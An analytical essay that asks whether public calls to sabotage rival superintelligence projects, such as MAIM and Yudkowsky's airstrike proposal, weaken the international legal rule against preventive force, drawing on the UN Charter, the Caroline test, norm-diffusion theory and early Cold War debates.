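# Does publicly advocating sabotage of rival AI projects make preventive attack more acceptable?

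## What has been proposed in public, and in what form

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, some prominent Western authors have publicly argued that governments will, may or should disable such projects in other countries before they succeed. The methods they discuss range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres, the large buildings where companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

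People disagree about whether such attacks would work and about the effects of advocating them. Critics say that advocacy makes force against a merely possible threat look like an ordinary policy tool and invites rivals to adopt the same reasoning. Defenders answer that the data centres are vulnerable whether or not anybody says so, and that governments behave more predictably when everyone knows their positions. The debate centres on a handful of texts, and readers have interpreted their proposals quite differently.

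### Why a rival's superintelligence might frighten a government

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They argue that a state in control of a superintelligence would have something like an unlimited staff of superhuman scientists and engineers, and could field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Their examples include sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, systems that find mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Any of these would weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. They call the eventual result a "strategic monopoly", and compare its holder to the Conquistadors facing the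 Aztecs. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post that launched the paper, Hendrycks concedes that getting around nuclear deterrence is "a high bar". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Weapons that fall short of it could still matter a great deal. For example, a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once would let its owner coerce rivals without disturbing the nuclear balance.

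A government also has reason to fear that its rival will build the system and then lose control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja, points out that the damage could spread beyond the rival's borders, so even its allies would have grounds for alarm. The government therefore does not have to decide whether it expects its rival to be competent, because both success and failure would be bad for it.

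The urgency comes from what MAIM's proponents call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that any state could pull decisively ahead, and note that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become unbridgeable once AI does the research at machine speed. This may be the most basic disagreement in the debate. If leads compound in that way, waiting is dangerous. Otherwise, a rival's superintelligence is another military asymmetry of the damaging but bearable kind that states have often tolerated, and the case for attacking over it mostly disappears.

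The authors think MAIM follows if leads do compound. If every major power can wreck every other's AI projects, and would sooner do so than live at a rival's mercy, then nobody gains by racing for dominance, because rivals would destroy the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that the likeness is loose. A state acting under MAIM disables a project that has not yet hurt anyone, rather than retaliating for an attack.

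Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly forceful steps against a rival's AI project. The first step is espionage, followed by covert operations that degrade the rival's work, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably not be needed. The next step is ordinary conflict between states, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. They want governments to tell one another in advance what the steps are. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and some way for rivals to see what is going on inside them, so that nobody strikes out of ignorance.

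### Preventive or preemptive

Military writers distinguish two kinds of first strike. A preemptive attack is force used against an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is force used against a threat that may arise later. Bombing an airfield where bombers are already fuelling for a raid is preemptive, while bombing the factory because in five years it may have built enough bombers to win a war is preventive. Preemptive attacks are much easier to justify, both in law and in ordinary moral judgement.

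By these definitions, nearly everything in the MAIM literature is preventive, because the imminent event is the completion of a machine, and the feared attack would come later, if at all. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* accurately uses "preventive sabotage", but the TIME op-ed that accompanied its launch, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, uses "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect states to threaten to "preemptively sabotage" any project they perceive as an imminent threat to their survival.

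Those who call an attack on a rival's AI project "preemptive" argue that once the rival alone holds superintelligence, it is too late to do anything, so the last moment for self-defence comes before the project is finished. Even if this is persuasive, it extends the word "imminent" from an attack to a capability. The same reasoning would fit any weapon that a worried government has ever believed to be decisive. Whether governments and lawyers should accept the wider meaning is an open question, and calling the attack "preemptive" assumes that they should.

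### Airstrikes in defence of a treaty

The public argument is older than MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He explained what he wanted instead in a TIME article published on 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

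Yudkowsky called for an end to all large training runs and a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also called for immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. The article became notorious because he wrote that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" is building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, though he has since objected to readers who thought he was proposing nuclear strikes.

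Readers on the forum LessWrong immediately disagreed about what sort of proposal Yudkowsky's article was making. One defended him by arguing that treaties with clear limits and known enforcement make shooting less likely, as people generally accept for chemical weapons. Another replied that a treaty binds only those who sign it, and that bombing a country that never joined is simply imposing one's will on it. A third called the article a demand for unprecedented norms that would probably end in preemptive war, though "preventive war" would be the better term.

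The words "outside the agreement" support a good part of the objectors' case. Yudkowsky ties force to a treaty whose ban would also bind the enforcers, which distinguishes his proposal from a national policy of attacking competitors. But the country being bombed would not have agreed to the treaty. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he acknowledges that the law he wants is force, and adds that it is force "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Any government could avoid the airstrike by not building the cluster, but having that option falls short of consent.

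### Describing, predicting, recommending, threatening

Yudkowsky plainly tells governments what to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to classify because it moves between several kinds of statement, sometimes within a paragraph. An author can describe a vulnerability, such as a data centre that would be easy to disable, predict that states will attack it, or recommend that a government prepare to do so. A speaker who has the means can also threaten to attack unless the owner stops. Someone can describe a vulnerability without wanting anyone to exploit it, or predict an attack while dreading it, but someone who makes a recommendation or a threat of this kind supports the attack, or at least supports being ready for it.

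Hendrycks and colleagues cite the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project" and conclude that MAIM already describes the situation the AI powers are in. Hendrycks and Khoja later supported this by arguing that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Claims like these can be checked, and a reader of the launch post quickly disputed one of them, arguing that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks and that dozens of major data centre campuses have somewhat independent owners. If that is right, AI projects are less vulnerable at the lower rungs of the escalation ladder than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and MAIM depends more on physical strikes.

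The paper's abstract predicts just as plainly, with no "may", that any state's bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates this as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop one another from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks uses the forecast to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which he thinks "would be destructively sabotaged by rival states". That is advice to Washington to hold back, but the same forecast would sound like a threat if someone close to the American government made it to Beijing.

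Sabotage also appears in the recommendations of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their table of tame and wicked problems in AI policy lists "Prepare cyberattacks for AI datacenters" as a tame technical problem. Their executive summary ends with a list of ways states can safeguard their security, which includes "intelligence operations and targeted disruption." That phrase covers both preparing for disruption and carrying it out, which are different policies.

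In an appendix of questions and answers, the authors nevertheless deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. One fair reading is that they support a standing threat of sabotage but hope that no one ever has to carry it out, just as people can support nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety's political arm, on its page promoting the paper, announces that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". The LessWrong moderator who promoted the launch post, and who on the whole admired the paper, complained that the authors kept presenting things they wanted to happen as bound to happen, while also arguing that they were good ideas, in what felt like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. That seems right as a description of the prose, and this habit makes the paper hard to classify, because a forecast that helps to bring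 itself about is partly a recommendation.

The TIME op-ed goes furthest. It says that for MAIM to work, "the U.S. must make clear that any rival destabilizing AI project" will "provoke retaliation", and it calls for more cyberattack capability and more surveillance of foreign AI programmes to back this up. "Retaliation" is an odd word here, because the rival in the example has not attacked anybody. The op-ed recommends that the government make a threat, which is as close as private citizens can come to making one, because they have no forces of their own to commit. In the launch post, Hendrycks also suggests that states could use their ability to maim projects "as leverage" when they demand transparency from one another. That would attach a demand to the threat and go beyond stopping a single dangerous project.

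### Two versions of one sentence

One sentence in the executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* has two published versions, and a critic can make the paper sound more or less aggressive by choosing which to quote. In the summary that Hendrycks posted at the launch in early March 2025, states seeking to secure their own survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the arXiv preprint, as revised on 14 April 2025, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

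The second version describes a threat to attack rather than an attack, limits the target to destabilising projects rather than any competing project, and adds a purpose. In both versions, "may" is ambiguous. It can mean that states might do this or that they are entitled to. If it means they are entitled to, "may preventively sabotage" permits an attack on a project merely because it is a competitor, while "may threaten to sabotage" permits much less.

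The dates only weakly support the view that the proposal was softened under criticism between March and April. The milder idea, that states might threaten sabotage, was in print from the week the paper first appeared on arXiv, on 7 March. An op-ed published that week said that a state facing a rival's superintelligence "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which announced the paper, covers both threatened and actual sabotage by rivals. The blunter idea also survived the revision. In the April text, the abstract still describes bids for dominance being met with "preventive sabotage", and the summary still ends on "targeted disruption". The April text alone contains support for reading the paper as being about attacks or about threats of attack.

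In the September essay, Hendrycks and Khoja say the aim is deterrence, but they also want states to answer a determined racer with "escalating interventions", to show rising discomfort and a readiness to go further. They write that where other communication fails, early escalations are themselves a message that the rival has crossed a line. Such escalations are acts of sabotage, so on this account states would carry out the milder interventions and only threaten the more severe ones.

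The essay also contains a statement that does not quite fit the four kinds above. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously engineering their successors, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". This is a judgement that the attack would be justified, rather than a forecast or, strictly, advice, and they argue for it at some length. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the side that reaches for total dominance is the coercive one, and that pursuing such dominance can count as an act of war. In March the authors could say that they were only describing how frightened states behave, but that defence does not cover a claim about what is warranted.

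### How the texts compare

Such statements might affect other people's behaviour differently depending on whether the speaker is an official, whether the rule also applies to the speaker's own side, whether the force would be used under a treaty, and whether the speaker has said what would trigger it.

| Text | Speaker | Reciprocal or one-sided | Treaty or unilateral | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
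| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Private | Reciprocal: the ban binds every government, enforcers included | Treaty, with force reaching countries that never signed | Named: building a large chip cluster outside the agreement |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March and April 2025 | Private | Reciprocal: any state may expect sabotage, the US included | Unilateral at the base, with verification added later if possible | Mostly open-ended ("destabilizing" projects), with intelligence recursion as the clearest case |
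| TIME op-ed, March 2025 | Private | One-sided as advice, though the authors expect China and Russia to reason alike | Unilateral | Open-ended: any "destabilizing" rival project, above all one aiming at superintelligence |
| Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025 | Private | Reciprocal | Unilateral to begin with, growing into verified agreements | Named (intelligence recursion), with deliberate ambiguity around it |

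The speaker column has the same entry in every row, and the 2026 report on the subject from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would have that entry too. None of these texts commits a government to anything. Some of the writers are well connected, especially Schmidt, and a foreign analyst may wonder how far they speak for people in office, but these documents do not establish that MAIM is American policy.

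The table's cells on reciprocity also need careful reading. Hendrycks and colleagues state a rule for all states but address most of their advice to the United States. The op-ed shows how easily the general rule becomes a national one. It starts from a scenario in which Beijing is ahead and discusses what the United States should do about it. Only then does it note that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly if the Americans were ahead.

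In practice, the texts differ most in their triggers. A government that wants to avoid Yudkowsky's airstrike knows roughly what not to build, but to avoid being "destabilizing" it has to guess what its rivals will consider destabilizing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this complaint. They agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled definition) would not shape anyone's expectations, and they offer intelligence recursion as a firmer one. They then argue that precision is not essential. They point out that American generals have said a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but not how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival seems keen to test the threshold.

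Intelligence recursion is more definite than "destabilizing", but it is not remote enough for a prudent state to stay well clear of it. To show that governments must take the danger seriously, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for it, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on what AI-led research would make possible. Both companies are American, so by the essay's account, leading companies in Hendrycks and Khoja's own country intend to carry out the activity that would "clearly" justify disabling a data centre.

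## How open advocacy could weaken the rule against preventive attack

International law has a fairly strict rule against preventive force, which talk of sabotage could weaken by making such force look normal. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a Center for International Policy essay on the American strikes on Iran in 2026, gives the two standard exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself, alone or with allies, against an armed attack.

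The ban on threats matters because MAIM's proponents sometimes speak of attacking AI projects and sometimes only of threatening to. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A state therefore wouldn't avoid the rule by only threatening to bomb a data centre, even though threatening to bomb it is better than bombing it.

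The traditional rule on how early a state may defend itself comes from a dispute over an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the boat, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use Webster's formula as the test of imminence, and Britain described the right of self-defence in much the same terms in 1893, during an arbitration about fur seals.

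Some lawyers doubt that the Charter preserved even this limited right, since Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) counts the lawfulness of striking before an attack among the most contested questions in the field. The disagreement hardly matters for AI projects. If a government bombed a data centre because its rival might finish a superintelligence next year and might then use it, the attack would fail both Webster's test and the stricter reading of Article 51. To justify it legally, the government would need a new meaning of "imminent" or a new exception.

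### How much cyber sabotage the law already allows

Most of the sabotage that people discuss would be done by computer, where the law is much looser. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects". International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that the weapon and the intention do not decide the question. A cyber operation that burned down a data centre would therefore be treated much like a bombing, but one that caused a training run to produce a mediocre model probably would not.

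Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examined something close to MAIM a year before it was named. In a 2024 post drawn from the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train its AI. They think this would probably not be a use of force, and that the same is true of most cyber operations, including disruptive ones. Many scholars think Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has ever asserted this.

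Operations below that threshold can still be illegal. States may not coerce one another in matters each is entitled to decide for itself, and corrupting data to dictate China's choices might break that rule. Corn and Jensen would judge each case separately because there is so little state practice to guide them. They say they are not advocating such operations, but they conclude that international law does not prohibit them outright.

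This considerably weakens the normalization charge at the bottom of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues model their covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a rival's work, on Stuxnet, and a government could probably do some of it without breaching Article 2(4). A missile strike, at the top of the ladder, would need a legal justification, and Corn and Jensen do not think self-defence provides one. They consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack. They were writing about AI in general, so Hendrycks could fairly answer that they assessed a smaller threat than the one he has in mind.

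### Why an essay cannot change the law by itself

Governments rarely amend the Charter, but they reinterpret it through what they do and what they accept from one another. Customary international law, which is unwritten, changes in a similar way. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out two requirements for a customary rule. States must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*) rather than habit. Words can count as behaviour, so a diplomatic note or an official statement of doctrine is evidence of practice, just as a bombing raid is.

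What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advocate carries very little weight under the International Law Commission's account of how custom forms. The Commission says that what private actors do is not practice that forms custom, though it may help in assessing what states do. It treats legal scholarship as only a "subsidiary means" of working out what the rule is, and has in mind the most highly qualified legal writers, not AI researchers. The same doctrine would be American state practice if Schmidt announced it as secretary of defence, but as a private citizen he can only try to persuade whoever holds that office.

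A state that ruins a rival's training run and then denies it does little to change the law, because it has made no legal claim. Deterrence, however, requires governments to say beforehand what they would attack, and governments that care how this looks will also say why they are entitled to do it. Such a statement combines state practice with *opinio juris* (the belief that the law permits the practice), the two elements of customary international law. An open doctrine of deterrence is therefore much more likely to change the rule than secret sabotage, even if nobody ever carries out the threat.

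The Nicaragua judgment gives some reason to doubt that the rule would weaken. The judges reasoned that when a state excuses an apparent breach by appealing to an exception, it confirms the rule. A government that called its airstrike self-defence would be agreeing that airstrikes need an excuse. That seems right about whether the rule exists, but governments can keep confirming a rule for decades while the exception to it grows. Most lawyers also think that ordinary customary law cannot displace the core ban on aggression. The rule would more likely weaken through wider readings of "armed attack" and "imminent" than through open repeal.

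### From a justification to an exception

Private advocacy can weaken the rule only through governments. Experts would have to supply a justification, officials would have to use it, and other states would have to not object. After enough repetition, lawyers would start listing it among the exceptions. The process can fail at any step.

In a 1998 article, the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of how norms spread. The process begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper behaviour who name and frame a problem and try to win over governments. They cite Henry Dunant, among others, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, and other states then follow because they want to belong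 or to be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

MAIM's proponents look a lot like norm entrepreneurs. They have a memorable name for the practice, a frame borrowed from nuclear deterrence, and a nonprofit to promote it. They may still fail, since many new norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why tipping happens, only a rough observation that it seldom does before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to spread to the first twenty states, and then 48 more adopted it in twenty years.

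Those figures may be a poor guide here, because every government had to grant suffrage, whereas only a handful of states could make much use of a permission to attack AI projects. Such a permission could become accepted with the support of the United States and China, or even one of them, if most other governments stayed silent. A permission may therefore need far fewer active supporters than a new duty does.

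Experts have already begun offering justifications, and not only for MAIM. In the law journal article *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose loosening the necessity test so that a state could lawfully act against a "non-imminent and latent" threat. Their argument concerns AI with a physical body, and they admit that the conclusion is controversial.

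A more elaborate case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its Article XII cites the Charter's right of self-defence and adds that, given the scale and speed of the danger, "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions". Parties could use cyber operations or military force against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, including states that never joined. The *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack, but the draft would allow these measures when a government "imminently intends" to begin forbidden work.

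So far these arguments have passed from experts to other experts, and officials do not seem to have adopted them. Hendrycks and Khoja cite no government that has claimed a right to sabotage AI projects, and they would have had every reason to cite one if it existed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive advantage worth attacking over. That could change quickly, and officials usually find private doctrines useful only once a crisis arrives.

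### What other governments' silence would mean

If a state bombed a data centre and called it self-defence, other governments' reactions would matter at least as much as the attack. One scholar, writing about preemptive self-defence and the Bush administration's doctrine on the blog Duck of Minerva, argued that a norm's decline depends less on what countries like the United States or Israel do than on how everybody else responds. A breach that most governments condemn, as the Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981, can leave the rule about as strong as before.

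According to the International Law Commission, states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Covert sabotage often fails that test, and silence about it is then very weak evidence of what states think is lawful. The victim may think that its model trained badly, or it may know what happened and prefer not to name the culprit. The National (2026) describes a case of this in the United Arab Emirates, where officials disclosed an intrusion campaign against several sectors but did not say who was behind it. The writer suspected that the omission was deliberate, because naming an attacker raises unsettled legal questions.

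Under Article XII of the draft treaty, parties would explicitly agree not to treat one another's "measured" protective actions as provocative and that such actions are "not construed as an act of aggression", so they would give up their protests in advance. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would review each action afterwards. This might work among the parties, but a state outside the treaty would not have agreed to it. The UN Charter also takes precedence over its members' other treaties, so the attackers could not make a strike on such a state lawful by agreement among themselves.

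A more pessimistic view in the literature is that a looser standard was spreading long before anyone proposed MAIM. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2014), a peer-reviewed article, calls preventive self-defence "a cascading norm" in its subtitle, using Finnemore and Sikkink's term for a norm that has passed the tipping point. If that is correct, advocates of AI sabotage are arguing against a rule that others had already weakened. They would be responsible for less of the damage, but could more easily add to it.

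Careless vocabulary also helps weaken the rule. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone complains that politicians and journalists have conflated preemption with preventive war "in a very dangerous way". A state that calls a preventive attack preemptive doesn't have to ask anyone to change the rule, as long as its audience accepts the label.

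### "Allowing one to so act is to allow all"

The best-known statements of the general objection to preventive attack came after the United States asserted a right to strike early in its 2002 security doctrine. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, raised the objection in the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He described the argument that states may attack even when the weapons they fear "are still being developed", and feared that it would set precedents for the lawless use of force, "with or without credible justification" (UN News, *Addressing Assembly, Annan warns UN at crossroads over issue of unilateral action*, 2003).

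The last phrase is the most important part of Annan's argument. Even a justified preventive attack sets a precedent for the next government, which may have a weaker case and will judge that case for itself. Annan therefore did not need to show that any particular attack was wrong. But he also told the Assembly that denouncing unilateralism was not enough, and that states had to address the fears that make some countries feel "uniquely vulnerable".

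The high-level panel that Annan appointed answered the same argument in December 2004, beginning with its strongest point, that some dangers are too great to leave until they are imminent. The panel replied that a state with good arguments and evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise even preventive force. If the Council refuses, there will be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, since the threat is not imminent. The panel thought it too risky to accept unilateral preventive attack as lawful in a world full of perceived threats, and wrote that "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

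The panel objected to states deciding for themselves to use preventive force, not to preventive force as such. Its answer, to leave the decision to the Security Council, is hard to apply to superintelligence. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council could never authorise force against the countries that MAIM is mostly about. A frightened government might also say it has no time to try anything else.

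Hendrycks and Khoja would have trouble making that last reply. Another critic, David Abecassis, had objected that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answered that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. That would also leave some time to negotiate, and Webster's test requires a danger that leaves none. They may be right about the timing and about sabotage working, but the more time rivals have, the weaker their claim that the danger is imminent.

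### Who has made the charge against AI sabotage

The 2003 and 2004 statements apply naturally to MAIM, but its critics mostly argue about other things. The closest of the prominent critiques is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which RAND published on 13 March, about a week after the MAIM paper. It called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Annan had also objected to unilateralism. But the phrase describes only the threat itself, not whether making it would license others to make similar threats.

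When Mazarr summarised the RAND critique a year later, he listed the practical objections that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence would be too poor to justify starting a war, and that the doctrine would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He did not list the erosion of norms, but his remedy bears on it. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to preempt each other's AI progress, and he wants Washington to adopt this as official doctrine. Such statements would be state practice in favour of the existing rule, which critical essays are not. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have since argued for making the American AI industry more resilient, again mainly on grounds of stability.

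Other critics focus on different problems. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether the strategy would succeed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses how hard it is to see how far a rival has got. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI. They list "ambiguous stability" and "escalation" as drawbacks of a world of mutual sabotage threats. They also list "breaking international norms" as a drawback, but of a different scenario, an American national project to build advanced AI first.

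Critics more often imply than argue that open advocacy makes preventive attack more acceptable. An early LessWrong objection to Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, that he was demanding unprecedented norms, came closer to making this argument than most professional criticism of MAIM. This may be because the professional critics are strategists who think the policy will fail, so they have little reason to work out what would happen to international law if it caught on.

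### Norms that adapt

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to RAND that the state reaching for total dominance is the coercive one. They present the threat of sabotage as an effort to keep some balance of power, and call it potentially "proportionate and justifiable".

This has some merit as a moral argument. Someone who is about to acquire absolute power over others, and who won't let them check what he is doing, has little ground to complain that they fear him. The legal argument is much weaker. The UN Charter refers to "force" and "armed attack", not "act of war", which is their term for a bid for dominance. A company training a model in its own country has neither used force against anyone nor attacked anyone. Preserving the balance of power is also a very old reason for preventive war, and a rule that allowed it would have permitted many of the wars the Charter was meant to stop.

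They make a second argument under the heading "Norms will adapt to strategic realities". They grant that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that norms "should shift" towards accepting disruption "in the name of self-preservation" as national security experts come to understand the danger. They argue that governments will then not find it difficult to justify sabotage to other countries or to their own citizens.

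This describes normalization and approves of it, so it does not rebut the charge. An act that most governments would now condemn becomes one that they can easily defend. It also seems to conflict with the claim about self-defence, because norms do not need to adapt if sabotage already counts as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja probably mean that sabotage is justified today and that opinion lags behind, which would reconcile the two claims. But then they concede that a state acting before opinion catches up would be breaking the current norm.

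Advocates of sabotage could still deny that their advocacy changes norms. On their account, the strategic facts change norms, and would do so even if nobody had written about them. That is partly plausible, but experts have to "grasp" the implications of those facts, as Hendrycks and Khoja put it, before the facts can influence a defence ministry. An essay arguing that disruption is justified is one way to bring experts to that understanding.

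Norms do not reliably follow military advantage. Finnemore and Sikkink describe several that went against it. Commanders stopped treating captured medics as spoils of war, and in 1997 Britain and France backed a treaty banning land mines, although both produced them. The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also weaker than it seems. People came to accept the threat of retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is at least recognisable as self-defence, whereas accepting MAIM would mean accepting force against a country that has not attacked anyone.

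If a lead in AI compounds into permanent dominance, a somewhat weaker rule against preventive war could be worth accepting. Annan's objection would still apply to every later case, so whether the weaker rule would be worth accepting depends a lot on whether the exception would stay narrow.

### Whether the exception could stay with AI

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends, roughly, on three conditions that are not specific to AI: a rival is developing something that could give it decisive power, nobody can trust it not to use that power, and once the work is finished it will be too late to act. Even without superintelligence, engineers could make progress on some of the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, such as submarine-finding sensors and better missile defences. If the prospect of such weapons justifies disabling a data centre, it is hard to see why it would not justify disabling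 a laboratory that is building them directly.

Duck of Minerva made the same point about the 2002 debate. It argued that imminence is a fuzzy criterion, but that once governments relax it, nobody knows what will replace it, and the result is "more and more bogus claims" of self-defence.

A defender's best reply is to tie the exception to something that exists only in AI. Intelligence recursion is one candidate. The draft treaty offers a much more precise one, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which no one could apply to a missile laboratory. The draft also requires that force be a last resort, stop once the danger has passed, and not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. The drawback of the threshold is that it is well below what companies had already used to train leading models by 2023, and the draft presumes that anyone who crosses it without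 permission is aiming at superintelligence. The treaty's rationale is also narrower than MAIM's, because its drafters fear that superintelligence would kill everybody, including its makers. A government that merely dislikes falling behind could still cite that fear, but it would be dishonest to do so.

A treaty's numerical limits and procedures bind only the states that sign it, so others can adopt its reasoning without accepting those limits. The case for force against AI projects itself borrows reasoning in this way. To support Article XII of the draft treaty, its drafters cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Both extend a justification from nuclear weapons to computers, and a government targeting a third technology could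 cite the AI case in the same way.

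## What followed earlier public calls for preventive force

People were urging governments to destroy a rival's most dangerous technology long before AI became a concern. If open advocacy makes preventive attack more acceptable, the history of the past eighty years should show some sign of it. The effect is hard to isolate because most governments that defended preventive force also used it, so other countries were reacting to both the arguments and the attacks. The early Cold War is a useful exception, since prominent Americans openly called for an attack on the Soviet Union that never took place.

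### The American debate about attacking the Soviet Union

Until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, said in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would not let any country it wasn't firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone, 2003) finds similar proposals throughout the military and at the top of two administrations. Within months of the end of the Second World War, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet science and industry seemed to be approaching the ability to attack the United States, or even to defend against an American attack. The trigger was a capability, much as it is in the MAIM literature.

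Some private writers publicly called for preventive force. James Burnham, an anti-communist political theorist, argued that a sudden, massive blow was "morally obligatory" if it would save lives and lead to a better peace. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also wanted the Americans to act before the Soviets had the bomb, mostly by threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. His proposal is quite close to Hendrycks's suggestion that states use their ability to sabotage AI projects as leverage for transparency.

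Officials were more careful. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced planning, but leaders were "often cryptic" in advocating it because attacking first offended a powerful American ideal. In April 1950, NSC-68, the secret paper that set out American Cold War strategy, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would be "repugnant to many Americans".

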